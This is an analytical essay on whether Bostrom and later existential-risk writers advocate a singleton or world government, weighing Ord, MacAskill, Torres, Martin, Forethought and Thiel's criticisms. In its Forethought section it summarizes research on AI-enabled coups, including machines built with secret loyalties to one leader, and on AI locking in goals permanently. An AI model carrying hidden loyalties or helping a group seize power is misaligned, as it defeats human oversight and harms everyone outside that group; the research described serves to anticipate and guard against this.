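Bostrom and colleagues write in a footnote that scholars and philanthropists "should invest more in understanding global governance and possibilities for world government". They also say policymakers should put more effort into existing coordination problems, partly to gain experience for harder ones. These preparations are explicit recommendations, but only for research and practice. Someone who feared world government could support the research to learn how to avoid it.

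They also make a much more controversial suggestion, that preparing for a failure of coordination "could also involve" preferring paths of development that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilize the world if necessary. An actor with that much power might also use it unnecessarily.

Calling this an option is also problematic, because a singleton need not use its powers. An actor that could take control of the world whenever it wanted, and that nobody could stop, would already be a singleton or very close to one. Bostrom made a similar point in 2019, writing that if one actor had such an overwhelming advantage, a weak or latent form of global governance would presumably already exist.

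States could create the option less dangerously by agreeing in advance to give emergency powers to a joint body if, say, three-quarters of them voted that a catastrophe was near. No single actor would hold the option, although the states might not agree in time.

The rest of the paper also gives reasons to avoid concentrating power. Bostrom and colleagues point out that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They therefore want people to keep decent control over their own lives. They also think that everyone exposed to the risks of superintelligence should share its benefits, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. A singleton could meet these goals, but a company or state that took control in an emergency might not.

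### 2019: the vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's fullest discussion of global governance is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

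- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output lasting more than a decade. He chose a threshold well short of extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. Someone who values national sovereignty, for example, might still prefer a world government to a nuclear war.

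Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Which dangers call for global governance?

The strongest case for global governance comes from technologies that tempt powerful states to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a world in which a nuclear first strike is safe for the attacker. In the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate after an attack with missiles hidden on submarines. He asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect.

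Suppose each of two states values peace at 100, striking first at 80 and being struck at 0. If a state thinks its rival will strike with probability *p*, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − *p*), so striking is better when *p* is above 20%. Each state knows the other is making the same calculation, so fear alone could cause a war that neither wants. If certain retaliation reduced the value of striking first to 5, waiting would be better unless *p* was above 95%.

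A strong global institution could order both states to dismantle their weapons and then carry out inspections. Bostrom adds that the institution might keep some nuclear weapons in case anyone tried to rebuild an arsenal.

Global governance would also help when many small actions add up to a disaster. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that greenhouse gases would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C. Each state would prefer the others to pay for cutting emissions, and an effective global institution could compel them all to contribute.

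If a technology let individuals kill millions of people, Bostrom's main remedy would be extremely effective policing within each state, based on intensive surveillance. Global governance would also be necessary if some states refused to adopt such policing. He writes that a state that refused because its constitution protected privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it was otherwise well governed. His argument could therefore justify coercing a liberal democracy as well as a rogue state.

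Coordination would do less to prevent an accident that nobody foresaw. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that converts the Earth into a strange form of matter. Even a perfectly united humanity might go ahead with the experiment, because the scientists would believe it was safe.

Bostrom considers changing people's motives instead, but thinks this would usually give only partial protection. Suppose half of humanity would take a harmful action to save 1% of their income. If their altruism doubled, they would need a saving of 2%, but this would prevent disaster only if the action saved them between 1% and 2%.

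Changing motives looks more promising against the danger of a first strike, because only a few states have to change. Bostrom concedes that the danger would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks this would be difficult. But it may be no harder than persuading the same rivals to accept an authority above them, and it would not create a body that could become a tyranny.

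### A considerable reason, with drawbacks

Bostrom concludes that global governance and intensive policing together would protect civilization against most of these dangers. He calls this "a considerable reason in favor of bringing about those conditions", and later a pro tanto reason. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so someone who raises that probability from 10% to 30% should give the reason about three times as much weight. The reasons against might still outweigh it.

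Some of the drawbacks he lists also appear in his 2005 paper, such as the loss of competition between states and the danger that nobody could correct a world government that went bad. He adds that people might see a global institution as less legitimate than their own state because it would be further from them, and that it might drift away from the public interest.

On the other side, Bostrom mentions benefits that don't depend on the hypothesis, such as fewer wars, lower military spending and more trade. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance". He says that he discusses the drawbacks only briefly because they are well known, and that readers should not infer that he thinks they are weak. The paper therefore contains a detailed argument for one side and only a short list for the other, so it cannot support an overall recommendation.

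The argument supports only global governance by institutions that can resolve disputes that would otherwise devastate civilization, which includes preventing wars between great powers and stopping arms races in weapons of mass destruction. The institutions need not be able to make states cooperate on anything else. Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires more, including effective control over matters such as taxation.

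In practice the difference might be small. An institution that could disarm any great power against its will could probably also collect taxes from it. Bostrom also says that the argument alone does not require the institution to be legitimate. A superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would suffice. This doesn't mean he would welcome such a superpower, but it shows that the argument gives little basis for judging which kind of global authority would be good.

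### Can the world wait?

Bostrom doubts that it would work to leave things as they are until a black ball appears. A dangerous discovery might leave states only days to respond, but they take years to negotiate agreements and set up institutions, and one country may change its mind while the others are persuading another to join.

Bostrom points to nuclear weapons, a danger that both superpowers recognized. The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and he estimates that nuclear arms cost well over $10 trillion in total. Yet decades of effort have produced only limited disarmament. He acknowledges one encouraging example, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, but states had much less to lose by giving up those chemicals than by giving up nuclear weapons.

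The argument about timing makes it harder to treat his advice as purely conditional. If people must build the institutions before they know whether they need them, they have to weigh the probability of needing them against the drawbacks.

Bostrom's one outright recommendation on this is that "we should use times of relative peace" to build stronger ways of resolving international disputes. Better courts, treaties and inspections would all fit that description, and none of them has to be the highest authority.

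Bostrom suggests that people who want to protect civilization start with "partial solutions and low-hanging fruits". Most of his examples concern biotechnology. Governments could track key materials and equipment, check the backgrounds of workers in certain laboratories, protect whistleblowers, and strengthen the treaty that bans biological weapons. They could also require companies that sell biological supplies to find out more about their customers.

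He warns that these measures would cover only some dangers and might be temporary. He says people who can influence global governance should consider that fundamental change "may be the only way" to get general protection, but he leaves open whether they should pursue such change.

### A proposal based on companies and states

In 2025 Bostrom proposed "open global investment" as a way to govern the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Private companies would develop the technology, and investors worldwide could own shares in them. Governments would regulate the companies and limit the risk of a state seizing investors' property. States could add international agreements where these were useful and feasible.

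He compared this with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project, an international laboratory like CERN, and an international consortium like Intelsat, which ran communications satellites. He called his own model very imperfect, but argued that it was more practical and more inclusive in some respects, particularly if the technology was likely to arrive soon.

For this problem, he favoured an arrangement within existing states and markets over a new central authority. This does not conflict with his earlier work, since a method that is practical for the next few years may not solve problems that arise over the next thousand. The arrangement also would not rule out a singleton. If one company gained a decisive lead, millions of people might own shares in it while a few executives or one government controlled it. Someone with a billionth of the shares would be entitled to some of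 the profits but have almost no say in how the company used its power.

### Bostrom's statements compared

The table classifies the most important statements. Entries without quotation marks are paraphrases.

| Text | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| *Existential risks* (2002) | "creating an integrated international security system" | Outright recommendation |
| *Existential risks* (2002) | "Retain a last-resort readiness for preemptive action" | Outright recommendation |
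| *Existential risks* (2002) | "force or the threat of force would have to be used" | Conditional recommendation |
| *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004, later revised) | "it is a separate question what policies it makes sense to promote" | No recommendation |
| *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published 2006) | "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" | Definition |
| *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published 2006) | "more likely true than not" | Forecast |
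| *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published 2006) | "One reason for favoring the development of a singleton (of a good type)" | Pro tanto reason |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | Develop superintelligence only for the common good | Outright recommendation |
| *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018 version, published 2020) | "a feasible option (for some actor or actors) to establish a singleton" | Conditional recommendation |
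| *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018 version, published 2020) | "invest more in understanding global governance and possibilities for world government" | Outright recommendation |
| *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) | "a considerable reason in favor of bringing about those conditions" | Pro tanto reason |
| *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) | "build stronger mechanisms for resolving international disputes" | Outright recommendation |
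| *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) | "focus initially on partial solutions and low-hanging fruits" | Conditional recommendation |
| Paper on open global investment (2025) | Companies with shareholders around the world could develop advanced AI under government regulation | Pro tanto reason |

Bostrom qualifies his support more as the measures become more drastic. He recommends research, better dispute resolution and a shared security system outright, but mentions creating a singleton only as an option for an emergency.

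How much those qualifications matter depends on how likely Bostrom thinks the emergency is. If he expects it, his conditional recommendation is close to an unconditional one. In 2002 he wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. But his conditions require more than a likely disaster. Drastic measures must also be able to prevent it, and milder ones must be inadequate. He has never given a probability that all these conditions hold.

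## How have later writers on existential risk treated world government?

Toby Ord and William MacAskill, the philosophers who did the most after Bostrom to popularize the idea of existential risk, both think humanity must coordinate much better to survive, but neither calls for a singleton. They worry that a united world could make an irreversible mistake, so they look for ways to protect humanity without putting anyone in charge of it. Some other writers are more willing to accept a central authority.

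### How much coordination does Ord want?

Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. If the risk stayed at that level each century, humanity would have about a 58% chance of surviving three more centuries. Humanity has already survived about 3,000 centuries, and to have an even chance of surviving another 3,000, it would have to cut the risk to about one in 4,300 per century.

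Ord described what this would take in an essay for the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2021/2022* (2022). He wrote that humanity must first deal with the threats it already faces, such as nuclear war. Then it needs ways to prevent and respond to new threats, so that new technologies do not create dangers faster than anyone can deal with them. He thinks a large part of this has to come from international institutions.

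An institution with this job would have to be at the forefront of forecasting to see dangers coming. The public and the elites of many countries would have to trust it. Ord suggests that it could learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which tries to report the state of the science neutrally, with input from all nations. It would also need "extremely strong coordinating ability", because although every country gains from avoiding extinction, the burdens of any plan fall more heavily on some than on others.

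Countries would have to give up some sovereignty, which Ord admits they are not yet willing to do. He thinks new global crises might quickly move the idea "from unthinkable to inevitable". Like Bostrom, he points to the founding of the United Nations after the Second World War, though the strongest states kept their vetoes.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Ord said existential security was especially hard to reach because the world is so diverse and has "no kind of top level of governance". Readers could easily take this to mean that he wants to create one.

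World federalists have complained that Ord does not support world government. Martin (2023), in *Existential Risk to the Future of Humanity*, wrote that Ord rejects it as "a slippery idea" that could lead to tyranny, and wants only an international authority to work for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Martin's account of what Ord wants is too narrow, since Ord's essay for UNDP concerns every existential risk, including those from technologies not yet invented.

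Ord calls world government slippery because people use the term for different things. Some mean any arrangement under which countries can no longer wage war on one another, and he has little objection to that. Others mean a world with a single point of control, like one enormous country. He thinks this could increase existential risk by leading to global totalitarianism or by permanently fixing bad values. He guesses that humanity would be safer with the fewest binding constraints that could stop people in one or two countries from endangering everybody. He expects these to go beyond existing international law but stop well short of world government.

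Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century. On his estimate of the total, the risk would fall from about 16.7% to 15%. World government has traditionally been defended as a way to bring peace, but peace would achieve only a small part of the risk reduction Ord wants. Most of it would have to come from controlling dangerous technologies, which might require inspectors in laboratories even in countries that have no enemies.

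Ord compares the task to writing a constitution for humanity. National constitutions can last for centuries and can be amended as circumstances change. A state usually backs them and can overrule a rebellious province. A constitution for humanity would have to restrain nuclear powers without such a state or establish one, which would be a singleton if it were strong enough.

### Ord's worry about lock-in

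Ord assumes that humanity could reach existential security and ought to want it. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, criticizes researchers on existential risk for generally making the same assumption. The criticism matters in practice because somebody would have to decide which activities threaten humanity's future, and an agency with that power might ban a harmless technology or suppress a political movement in the name of survival.

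Ord told Fitch that institutions determined never to fail even once might "protectively overreach" without anyone noticing, and so diminish humanity's potential in a different way. In *The Precipice* (2020), he describes the loss of that potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures".

One of those futures, an unrecoverable dystopia, could arise because a small group forced it on everyone else, because nobody wanted it but people couldn't coordinate a way out, or because most people wanted it under a shared but mistaken ideology. A singleton is the obvious remedy when nobody wants the outcome, since it could impose the change everyone would welcome. But it would make the other two cases easier to bring about, because a small group would have only one government to capture, and a mistaken majority would have no dissenting countries to learn from.

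Ord recommends a culture of rigorous debate to guard against shared mistakes. He observes that an idea can spread for reasons other than its truth, but that truth counts for more where people argue carefully. A world government could protect such debate or outlaw it everywhere.

### Does the long reflection need a singleton?

Ord's plan has three stages, in which humanity reaches existential security, takes a long time to decide what to do with its future, and then does it. He calls the second stage the long reflection and thinks it could last for centuries. MacAskill had a similar sequence in mind by 2018, when he said in an interview quoted in *What is existential security* that the first stage was to reduce extinction risks "down basically to zero".

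Ord imagines a public conversation that people could join if they wished, while others got on with their lives. Participants might discuss how to govern settlements on other planets, and whether humans should remain alike or change their bodies and minds in many different directions. They would also consider whether to create a unified future or allow "a liberal diversity of futures", and whether separate civilizations would need a constitution to stop them destroying each other.

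Ord does not assume that the reflection would end in a singleton. He told Fitch that it might be best to settle millions of worlds and let each decide for itself. The reflection also need not end in the advanced future that Bostrom hoped for. If people chose, after careful thought, never to alter themselves or leave Earth, Ord could regard this as one way to use their potential, whereas under Bostrom's 2002 categories a permanent failure to become posthuman was a catastrophe.

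It is hard to keep these options open while people talk. If one country sent out self-reproducing space probes in the second decade, it might settle who gets the galaxy before others had finished discussing it. Some supporters of the long reflection therefore want to postpone large-scale space settlement and radical changes to human nature until the reflection is over.

Suppose ten powers could each break such a moratorium, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any decade. The chance that none of them does so for 300 years is

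0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

If only one power could break the moratorium, its chance of lasting would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If all ten powers could break it but watched each other and stopped 19 of every 20 attempts, the chance would be about 86%, which is higher than with a single power that nobody watches. The long reflection needs reliable enforcement, but this doesn't have to come from a supreme authority.

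Ten powers that enforced a narrow moratorium would therefore not be a singleton by Bostrom's strict definition. They might be one by the looser definition in Pablo's entry, which cites Ord's book as well as Bostrom's, because a humanity that held back for centuries to think would behave roughly like a coherent agent. The long reflection may presuppose a singleton in this weaker sense, but it does not follow that it presupposes a world government.

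Waiting would lose only a tiny fraction of the galaxies humanity can reach. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe carries about one part in five billion of them out of reach each year, so a 1,000-year pause would lose about one part in five million. If the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies humanity can reach, the pause is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of wasting the whole future by more than one in five million. The greater risk is that whoever enforces the pause refuses to end it.

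### MacAskill's case for many societies

MacAskill places more weight on preserving differences between societies. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that no present-day society has values good enough to make permanent, and that people should aim for a morally exploratory world, where better ideas and institutions tend to win out over time.

He uses ancient China to show how political unification can end this kind of exploration. During the Warring States period, Confucians, Mohists, Legalists and other schools competed for the attention of many rulers. The state of Qin, which governed on Legalist principles, conquered its last rival in 221 BC and tried to suppress the other schools. Qin fell after fifteen years, but the Han dynasty later made Confucianism the official doctrine, and it influenced Chinese government for most of the next two thousand years.

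MacAskill includes forming a world government among the events that could fix values for a very long time, along with developing artificial general intelligence and making the first serious attempts to settle space. He sees this as a reason to delay such events, though not necessarily a decisive one. His objection to a singleton is therefore mainly about timing, and someone who shares it could still favour a world government once people had learned much more about what is valuable.

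Many societies searching independently are more likely than one to discover an important moral truth. If each has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of twenty does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if just one society finds it and the other nineteen can't recognize the discovery, only one twentieth of the world gets it right.

The same arithmetic applies to bad ideas. If each of the twenty societies has a 5% chance of turning into an empire bent on conquest, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. A world that lets societies experiment therefore needs protection against the experiments that turn out most dangerous.

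MacAskill proposes protecting freedom of speech, so that good arguments can spread, and freedom to migrate, so that attractive societies grow and unattractive ones shrink. He also proposes charter cities, which have their own laws, where countries could try out new institutions on a small scale. He suggests that preventing one culture from conquering the others might require international rules against any country becoming too populous, just as competition law prevents a company from monopolizing a market.

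These rules would have to last and apply even to countries that disliked them. MacAskill calls this problem the lock-in paradox, meaning that a world may need to lock in some institutions to avoid locking in everything else. It resembles the old question of whether a tolerant society should tolerate people who want to abolish tolerance.

His comparison with competition law makes the paradox harder to resolve. A regulator can break up a monopoly because the state enforces its decisions and no company has an army. But the country closest to dominating the others would be the hardest to restrain. A country with 30% of the world's military power might back down if the others acted together against it, but once it had 60%, they would probably be too late. The rule would need to take effect early, while the rising country could still claim it had done nothing wrong.

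A world authority could enforce the rule more reliably, but it would itself be the concentration of power the rule was meant to prevent. MacAskill's position is most consistent if the societies enforce a short list of rules on one another and leave everything else open. This is less secure than a singleton, so he has to accept some extra risk of war or conquest in return for a better chance of correcting moral mistakes.

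### Who has favoured a central authority?

In the 2018 book chapter "Superintelligence and the Future of Governance", the philosopher Émile Torres defended a singleton more openly than Bostrom had. Torres later became one of the harshest critics of this line of thought.

Torres began by arguing that biotechnology and similar fields were giving small groups, and perhaps individuals, the power to do harm that once only states could do. Some scholars had suggested that states should respond with mass surveillance, even if it meant some loss of liberty. Torres thought this would fail because the same technologies were making states vulnerable to their own citizens, and so less able to enforce their laws and protect citizens from each other.

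Torres saw only one plausible way out, a world order they called a supersingleton, which would be run by a friendly superintelligence and based on a new social contract between it and humanity. They concluded that researchers should prioritize the control problem, which is how to make sure that such a machine would benefit people.

Torres's argument goes further than anything in Bostrom's main writings on singletons. Bostrom listed a friendly superintelligence as one possible singleton, whereas Torres presented it as the only apparent escape. The argument has a serious gap, because people can resist or replace a ruler who breaks an ordinary social contract, but they could not do this to a machine powerful enough to police the whole world. The contract would therefore give them no protection beyond the machine's own friendliness. The premise about small groups is also open to doubt, since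 states built the nuclear and biological weapons that have endangered humanity so far, and restraining states is a different task from watching everyone.

Martin wants an authority made up of people. He considers Ord's recommendations "a prescription for failure" because they leave sovereign states and their armies in place. He wants the world to ratify the Constitution for the Federation of Earth, drafted by world federalists, which would give power to an elected world parliament. He compares present-day humanity to a body without a brain. The parliament would serve as that brain, advised by specialized agencies that study the planet as a whole.

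The proposed federation would have no armed forces of its own, so Martin's world government might be too weak to be a singleton.

*Singleton*, a forum post on one-world governments, takes neither side. It is mostly a plan for research into whether the gain in safety would exceed the risk of tyranny.

Popular revolutions would be weak evidence, because a tyranny with advanced surveillance could presumably prevent them. The author would concentrate on regimes that changed from within, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, China after Mao, and Britain as it slowly became a full democracy. An informal look at such cases suggested that dictatorships are not very stable. This surprised the author, who had expected that a society that became a surveillance state would remain one.

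Researchers would next build small models of particular questions, such as how centralization affects corruption, fit them to some countries and test them on others. The author gives the example of Britain, which installed many surveillance cameras without becoming repressive. It would be useful to know why that happened and whether it would happen again. But Britain has free elections and many free neighbours, so we can't tell from its experience what cameras would do under a government with neither.

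The author also responds to people who say they would oppose any singleton that lacked some favourite safeguard, such as American-style freedom of speech. Some existing democracies probably lack that safeguard too, and anyone who would rather live in one of them than see humanity die out is treating the safeguard as something to weigh against other risks. This argument works against someone who calls the singleton worthless, but not against someone who thinks the missing safeguard would make it likely to become a tyranny.

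One reader replied that the author was not a social scientist and should first have asked the experts what they already knew. Another mentioned having written a magazine article called "The Singleton Solution" in 2011. Some people on the fringes of the field were evidently enthusiastic about the idea, though there was no such enthusiasm in the field's best-known books.

### Forethought on keeping power divided

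More recent work has moved from world government in general to control over artificial intelligence. Much of it comes from Forethought, a research organization where MacAskill works.

One reason for the change is the argument that AI could make lock-in far more durable. In "AGI and Lock-in", Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced machines could preserve a detailed set of goals without error and run an institution that pursues them for millions of years. Human rulers die and their successors may change course, but a machine could keep copies of its original instructions and check itself against them. If they are right, even a small chance that one group takes control of the world matters a great deal.

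In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a group might use AI to seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and these people can refuse. An army of machines that obeyed one leader would remove this check. Designers might also build secret loyalties into the machines, or one group might have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

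They propose dividing power inside the institutions that build and use AI. Developers would make systems that refuse to help with a coup, and independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties. No single official or executive would control the most capable systems, and several bodies, such as different branches of government, would have access to them. These safeguards would be useful in a world of many states, but a world government would need them even more, since there would be nobody outside it to resist a coup.

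Forethought's researchers disagree less about tyranny itself than about whether a single AI project would make it more likely. In 2024 Davidson and Hadshar considered a proposal to merge the leading Western AI projects into one. They thought the effects on security and on the race with China could be good or bad, but that a merger would concentrate power by removing the rivals that keep each project in check. They tentatively opposed it.

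MacAskill and Hadshar were more open to an international project. In 2025 they examined Intelsat, a satellite consortium that several countries founded in 1964. Members had votes roughly in line with their investment. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, so it could lead the project and block decisions, but on important matters it also needed the support of members with at least another 12.5%. The founding agreements were temporary, so members could start quickly and negotiate permanent terms later.

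A consortium like this would be an ordinary part of global governance unless it built a machine that gave it a decisive lead over everyone else. Its voting rules would then in effect become the world's constitution. The 12.5% requirement would protect billions of people who had never voted for it, but only while the machine, or the people operating it, abided by the vote.

### What each of them endorses

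The table sorts the authors by the kind of order they support. Ord is the hardest to place, because binding constraints on the great powers would go well beyond any existing treaty.

| Author or work | Position | Means of keeping power divided or accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Torres in 2018 | A singleton | A social contract with a friendly superintelligence |
| Martin | A world government, perhaps too weak to be a singleton | An elected parliament and no armed forces |
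| Ord | Stronger treaties and agencies | Few binding constraints, under a constitution that later generations can adjust |
| MacAskill in 2022 | A deliberately divided world, at least for now | Free speech, migration, local experiments and limits on dominant countries |
| Forethought's work on AI | Divided control over AI, possibly including an international project | Audits, shared access and voting rules that prevent one member from deciding alone |
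| *Singleton* | Undecided until there is more research | No particular design |

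## Who reads the singleton as advocacy for world government, and do their arguments hold?

Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, accuses Bostrom of wanting a world government. Other critics think Bostrom's reasoning leads towards one even if he never calls for it. They blame his ethics, his view of politics, or his limited attention to safeguards.

### Does Bostrom call for world government?

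Thiel made his accusation in an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. He was discussing the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who rules the world before the end of history. Two stories from around 1900 describe such a ruler, but Thiel thinks they share a plot hole, because neither explains why people would submit to him. His own explanation is that people since 1945 have feared weapons that could destroy everything, so a would-be world ruler could win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising safety.

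The interviewer, Peter Robinson, showed a 1946 film about the choice between "one world or none". He then read a sentence from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as a recent example of the same idea, but misquoted it. Bostrom wrote that reliably solving problems of international coordination requires "effective global governance". Robinson dropped the word "reliably" and added a list of problems that included nuclear weapons and pandemics. Bostrom was making the narrower point that a state with perfect control over its own citizens might still start a war. His main remedy for a pandemic that one person could cause was policing within each state.

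Thiel went further, describing Bostrom's solution as "effective world government with extremely effective policing" that would stop dangerous technologies and force people not to hold overly diverse views. In a series of four lectures in 2025, he named Bostrom as one of the "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), which is based on recordings. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’* reports that Reuters, the Guardian and the Washington Post also obtained transcripts and confirmed that they were authentic.

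Thiel's switch from "governance" to "government" is a fairly small error, because Bostrom discusses "a global governance institution capable of imposing its will on any nation", which most people would call a government.

Bostrom does not want to stop science, though Thiel accuses him of it. He dismisses a complete halt to research as a non-starter, and presents better policing and global governance as a way of "making it safe to continue scientific and technological development". He has warned against stopping technological progress since 2002, when he listed a world government that did so as an existential catastrophe.

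Bostrom does want to slow some research. He recommends "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage work on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for easier access to bombs. He would also rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order than let anyone buy a machine to make their own. He sees a reason to have a global authority that could enforce such restrictions.

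Thiel's remark about diverse views is also misleading. Bostrom considered changing people's motives so that fewer of them would want to destroy civilization, and concluded that this would achieve little. Suppose the number of such people needed to cause a disaster with some new weapon is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on. Halving the number of would-be destroyers moves that number down by only about 0.3 of a range. By Bostrom's figures, the risk falls by about 10% if their number now spans three ranges, and by about 5% if it spans six. He also lists the suppression of unpopular beliefs among the dangers of surveillance.

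Bostrom gives a pro tanto reason for stronger global governance but declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against, so he stops short of arguing for world government overall. Thiel is not the only reader to miss this distinction. The Next Web (2019) summarized Bostrom's four possible ways to stabilize the world as a list of things "we need to do", ending with "establish a one-world government", though it added that he was not endorsing his hypothesis as correct. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critic called the proposal Bostrom's "plan". When a reader objected, the critic admitted to having been "a little sloppy" and agreed that the argument was only pro tanto.

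### Is the fear of catastrophe itself the danger?

Thiel has a better argument that doesn't depend on what Bostrom recommends. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale quotes him telling the *New York Times* that "one-world governance" is the default political solution to existential risks. If so, someone who sincerely warns about extinction could unintentionally help a tyrant gain power. In a lecture quoted by the magazine Arc, Thiel says that frightened people choose "peace at any price" and don't think hard enough about the terms.

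Thiel's worry is reasonable, and Caplan expressed much the same one in 2008. But the Cold War doesn't support the idea that fear leads easily to world government, since both superpowers kept their sovereignty and most of their weapons. A more sudden danger might have a different effect, but Thiel would need to explain why.

Thiel told the Hoover Institution that people should be "way more worried" about a one-world state than about Armageddon, because no one worries about such a state. Neglect can be a reason to study a danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. Caplan's chapter and Bostrom's own warnings also show that some people have worried about this one.

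Thiel also uses "one-world state" very broadly. Reason reports that he described tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as features of an "Antichrist-like system". If arrangements like these count as steps towards a one-world state, then Bostrom and most finance ministers support such steps.

In July 2026, after Thiel had published the argument, Fortune (2026) observed that his Antichrist looks exactly like "the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel". That may explain why the argument appeals to him, but it does not show that he is wrong. His objections to a world state itself are serious. He compares it to an East Germany that nobody could escape, and expects very high taxes where nobody can move away. Bostrom similarly warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure".

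### What did Torres accuse Bostrom of?

Émile Torres, who had defended a singleton in 2018, published essays in *Aeon* and *Current Affairs* in 2021 attacking longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a reply. Torres answered it passage by passage in *A Harmful Idea*, accusing Bostrom of an "apparent endorsement" of invasive global surveillance and of endorsing preemptive war to ensure that humanity becomes posthuman.

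Neither accusation is directly about world government, though global surveillance might require something close to one. Bostrom's support for surveillance is pro tanto, like his support for global governance. The accusation about war has more basis. He told states to be ready to use force as a last resort against an existential catastrophe, and in 2002 he counted a permanent failure to become posthuman as one. But his example of such a threat was a machine that could destroy the biosphere. If we read him as literally as Torres does, he would also allow an attack on a world government that had permanently banned advanced technology, which would be an odd position for an advocate of world government.

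Balwit objected that Torres treated statements in academic philosophy papers as direct advice. Torres replied that research on existential risk "makes, and aims to make, prescriptions". Torres is right about this. Bostrom published *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in the journal *Global Policy*, and the paper opens with a list of policy implications. One is that civilization would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general ability to deal with technologies that let individuals cause mass destruction. But the list includes no recommendation to set up a world government. The closest is the advice to build better ways of resolving international disputes.

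### Does Bostrom's ethics commit him to a singleton?

A person can be committed to a conclusion without stating it. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a rule called "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. A critic could use it to construct the following argument:

1. People should do whatever makes an existential catastrophe least likely.
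2. Creating a singleton would make an existential catastrophe least likely.
3. Therefore, people should create a singleton.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows even though Bostrom declines to draw it. Torres does not make this argument but takes the same general approach. Torres claims to be criticizing the view Bostrom articulates, not Bostrom himself.

The second premise is the weaker one. Bostrom argues that a good singleton would reduce certain risks, such as arms races. The premise also requires that a singleton would reduce the total risk, which includes the risk of a bad singleton, itself an existential catastrophe. Whether it would depends on how likely a singleton is to become a permanent tyranny and how dangerous it would be to create one, as the break-even calculation showed.

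Even a singleton that reduced the total risk might not be the best choice. Suppose the risk is 20% if nothing changes, 15% with a singleton, and 12% with narrow treaties and good inspections. Someone who follows maxipok should choose the treaties. Maxipok also allows waiting, if people could learn to build a safer singleton later and the delay was not too dangerous.

Critics often object that the enormous numbers in longtermist arguments seem to justify almost anything. Suppose the future could contain 10¹⁶ people. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would then save 100 million lives on average, which might seem to outweigh the loss of national sovereignty. But if a permanent tyranny would waste the same future, increasing its probability by one in 100 million would cancel the whole benefit. Large numbers make it more important to get the decision right, but they don't show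 whether a singleton would raise or lower the total risk.

Bostrom also has a defence against the first premise, because he presents maxipok as a "rule of thumb for moral action" and accepts that there are moral goals besides avoiding existential catastrophe. This matters in extreme cases. Torres mentions an example by the mathematician Olle Häggström in which someone could use Bostrom's claims to argue for a nuclear attack on Germany. Someone who treats maxipok as a rule of thumb can refuse to kill millions of innocent people for a tiny reduction in risk.

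This defence is limited, because most rules of thumb give way when something much more important is at stake, and on Bostrom's account few things are more important than avoiding existential catastrophe. He could refuse to commit an atrocity to satisfy the rule, but he would find it harder to reject a peaceful, democratic world government just because people are attached to their own countries.

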